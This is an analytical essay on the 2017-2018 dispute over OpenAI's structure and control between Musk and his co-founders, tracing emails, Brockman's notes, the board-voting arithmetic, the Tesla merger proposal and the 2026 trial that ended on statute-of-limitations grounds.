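The emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI. He filed in state court on 29 February 2024, and five days later OpenAI published a few of his old emails in reply. He dropped that case in June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court in August, according to a brief by OpenAI (2025). In December 2024 OpenAI released a much larger batch of emails and texts. Musk's lawyers then obtained Brockman's private notes and quoted them in a court filing. OpenAI published longer extracts in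 January 2026 in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The trial began in Oakland, California, in the last week of April.

Each side chose what to publish and cut quotations in its own favor. Musk's lawyers quoted him from a September 2017 call as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the fuller notes of the call, he was asking how to turn the nonprofit into a philanthropic "B-corp or C-corp or something". A B-corp, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose, and a C-corp is an ordinary company. When OpenAI summarised an email in which Musk said he would have "initial control" of the new company, it left out his next words, "but this will change quickly", though it printed the whole email underneath. Most of the passages on Musk's donations and the 2017 talks are redacted in OpenAI's 2025 brief.

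### Agreement on a for-profit

Musk doubted the nonprofit structure before OpenAI launched. In November 2015 he told Altman, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit".

By the summer of 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about the nonprofit too, because computers cost so much. Sutskever wrote to Musk on 12 July that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that its hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year. The next day Brockman texted Zilis, then Musk's liaison with the lab, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Brockman soon proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit in 2018 and work on both AI research and hardware. When OpenAI's software beat leading players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches on 11 August,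 Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

Musk did not defend a purely nonprofit OpenAI in 2017, though he said on a call that September that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". OpenAI calls this "the exact structure OpenAI has today". That is an overstatement, because the nonprofit now controls the company, and nothing in the published notes of the call gives it that control.

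### Musk's terms and the board arithmetic

The founders then had to decide who would own and run the new company. On 4 September Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60% of the shares. According to OpenAI, Musk also said he needed to be chief executive.

Musk emailed Sutskever and Brockman his plan for the board just after midnight on 13 September. The first investors, overwhelmingly Musk, would appoint four directors. Ordinary shareholders would elect three, who in practice would be Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Other investors and independent directors would join until the board had about 12 members, or more likely 16. At that size Musk would have what he called "25% influence", his minimum comfort level.

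| Board size | Musk's seats | Co-founders' seats | Other seats | Musk's share of votes | Votes needed to add a director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% | 15 |

Musk's proposed voting rule would have let him keep his majority on the board. Nobody could join unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, which on a board of seven means six votes. If Musk's four appointees had refused, a newcomer could have got three votes at most, and the board would have stayed at seven. The same rule applied to removing directors, so the other three could not have voted his appointees out.

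This is an inference from the email, and Musk did not say he would use the rule this way. The rule would also have let any two of his co-founders block a newcomer they took for his ally. Large investors would probably have pressed for seats. Musk wrote that board votes almost never come down to one person, and that if everyone they invited onto the board was against them, "we should probably lose". Still, he could have kept his control from changing quickly.

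Musk gave the jury the same assurance in 2026. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reported his testimony that new shareholders would have diluted his control, as had happened at Tesla, where he once had a majority stake and now holds about 15%. OpenAI replied that nothing guaranteed he would give up his board majority. The Tesla comparison holds for his shares, because an owner's percentage falls whenever a company issues new shares to other people, but not for the board, where he could have kept his majority by refusing to add directors.

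### The objection of 20 September

Musk ended his board email by saying he had "a really good feeling about this". Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. to house the new venture.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been about to make their final commitment when they realised they had made a mistake. They told Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he didn't want that, but had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They shared Musk's fear that the head of DeepMind would create an AI dictatorship, and thought it unwise to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator instead.

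They also had doubts about Altman. They could not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. But they credited him with having "stood his ground" on long-term control when they were ready to drop the question.

Musk answered that afternoon, "Guys, I’ve had enough." He told them they could either leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a startup. In a second message, he withdrew the offer they had been discussing. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

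### Tesla, and the last weeks

According to OpenAI, Musk told his co-founders a few weeks later that the for-profit could never have raised enough money, and began arguing for merging OpenAI into Tesla. Brockman was already weighing the idea on 6 November 2017, when he wrote that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla". Musk therefore raised it before January 2018, the date in OpenAI's earlier timeline. He offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially.

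Zilis testified that Musk had considered putting Altman on Tesla's board in late 2017. "There was a time where that was on the table," she told the jury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). Her wording leaves open whether Musk made the offer. She was close to both sides. Musk's lawyer described her relationship with Musk as at times romantic, and in a pretrial order the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) called the relationship "highly relevant" to her credibility. But her testimony fits the timing of Brockman's notes.

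The team did not want to work at Tesla and looked for money elsewhere. One idea was an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, which OpenAI hoped would bring in $10 billion. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed to it in mid-January 2018. On 31 January he rejected it in the email where he warned of "certain failure relative to Google".

In that email, Musk named two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "Perhaps both simultaneously". He did not write that the lab would fail unless it merged into Tesla, which is how OpenAI summarises the email. He also gave his clearest written warning that he might leave. If his co-founders did not fix things, he said, he would cut his involvement to almost nothing and "publicly reduce my association", because people thought he had more influence over OpenAI and spent more time on it than he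 did.

Within days Musk forwarded an email in which someone else suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that Tesla's revenue would pay for the research. Musk called this "exactly right" and said Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google, though he still thought the odds were small.

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February. By OpenAI's account, he encouraged them to pursue their own plan to raise billions a year and said he would do advanced AI research at Tesla, the only place he believed could get that much money. His resignation took effect the next day.

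### Did his co-founders want him gone?

Musk testified at the trial that he lost trust in stages. He said the "final straw" was that Sutskever and Brockman "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously". He concluded that they really wanted a for-profit in which they would own as much as possible, Bloomberg reported. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Altman and Brockman instead told the jury that Musk had demanded control and, when they refused, stopped funding OpenAI, tried to absorb it into Tesla and left it to fail.

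The email of 20 September partly supports Musk. In it, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions, and wrote, "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation". But they also offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire if working with him required it, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to own as much as possible.

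Musk also had a reasonable claim to some initial control, because he was paying for most of the lab. According to Brockman's notes of a conversation that autumn, Musk complained that he had never expected to provide 70% of the cash, and that people whose names were on OpenAI's website had given nothing.

The same notes contain the strongest evidence for Musk's side. OpenAI says that after Brockman and Sutskever's refusal in September, Musk asked them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit its staff. On 6 November Brockman wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added that if they were running a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He wrote that if they went ahead without Musk, "his story will correctly be that we weren’t honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit.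 He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

OpenAI says these lines show Brockman and Sutskever deciding not to deceive Musk. It says they thought it would be dishonest to accept his terms and create a for-profit later, so they never accepted them. OpenAI admits that they privately considered removing Musk from the board, but says they decided against it. Brockman recorded that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out", and Altman also wanted him to stay on the board.

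This reading is believable for November, because Brockman was writing about what he must not tell Musk and what Musk could fairly say if they went behind his back. It fits less well with his email to Musk of 31 January 2018, in which he wrote that OpenAI must "Try our best to remain a non-profit", after writing privately that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He did not promise to stay a nonprofit, and in the same email he told Musk that investors were far keener than donors and that Altman was working on another way to raise money. Musk could have guessed from this that a for-profit was still possible, but Brockman did not tell him plainly that he preferred one.

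No published email shows the others forcing Musk out. They wanted him to leave at one point, and he was threatening to do so. He left when they would not follow him to Tesla.

### Checking the 2023 accounts

Semafor correctly reported that Musk tried to take control and that his co-founders refused, but it dated the bid to early 2018, after he had withdrawn those terms. The New York Times's date of late 2017 was closer. Semafor also reported that Musk stopped his payments after he left. By Ortutay's dates, he gave his $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, so the money stopped about nine months before he resigned. His donations were quarterly, so he had probably missed one before the September email. OpenAI wrote that Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

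Those dates also make OpenAI's 2018 promise that Musk would "continue to donate" look misleading. But he had also paid the rent on an office building for the lab, and if he was still paying it, the promise was partly true.

Isaacson was right about the Tesla proposal, and Altman's texts make Isaacson's account of the share offer more believable. In October 2022, after Musk complained, Altman asked Zilis how to answer, then wrote to Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity when it set up the capped-profit company, "which you didn’t want at the time", and was still happy to give him some. Altman added that he had no equity himself, which is close to what Isaacson reports him saying when he met Musk four months later. The texts don't prove that Altman repeated the offer at that meeting.

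The evidence supports OpenAI's original explanation more than Semafor's sources suggested, but the conflict that OpenAI called a "potential future" one already existed. By the time Musk left, he had told his colleagues that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. He had also helped to recruit Karpathy from OpenAI to Tesla in 2017, after OpenAI researchers spent time improving Tesla's self-driving software at his request. Bloomberg reported that at the trial, OpenAI's lawyer showed jurors an email in which Musk told a Neuralink executive that he had "no problem" with the company pitching jobs to OpenAI's staff. Musk answered that people should be free to work where they want, but he was a director of OpenAI at the time.

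### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The trial could have settled some of this, but the jury never reached it. Musk had brought 26 claims in federal court. Just before the trial he dropped his fraud claims, which left two, Fortune (2026) reported. These were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI had misused gifts made for a particular charitable purpose. Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear and let a jury hear the charitable trust claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI's founding certificate gave him some support on the open-source condition, since it said the lab would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

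The case depended on whether Musk had sued within the statute of limitations, which was three years for breach of charitable trust. He filed in August 2024, so he needed to show a breach that he could not have discovered before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Altman had sent a draft of the announcement to Musk, who asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

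The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors also found for Microsoft on the same ground.

The verdict implies that the jurors rejected Musk's account of when he could have known about the alleged breach. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form and never decided whether a breach had occurred, so Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, was right that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, overstated the verdict when he told reporters that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts".

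Musk said he would appeal. In a post quoted by The Decoder (2026), he wrote of Altman and Brockman's alleged theft of a charity, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" An appeal on the timing would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported this finding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. As of early December 2026, there is no known report that he has filed the appeal or that a court has ruled on one.
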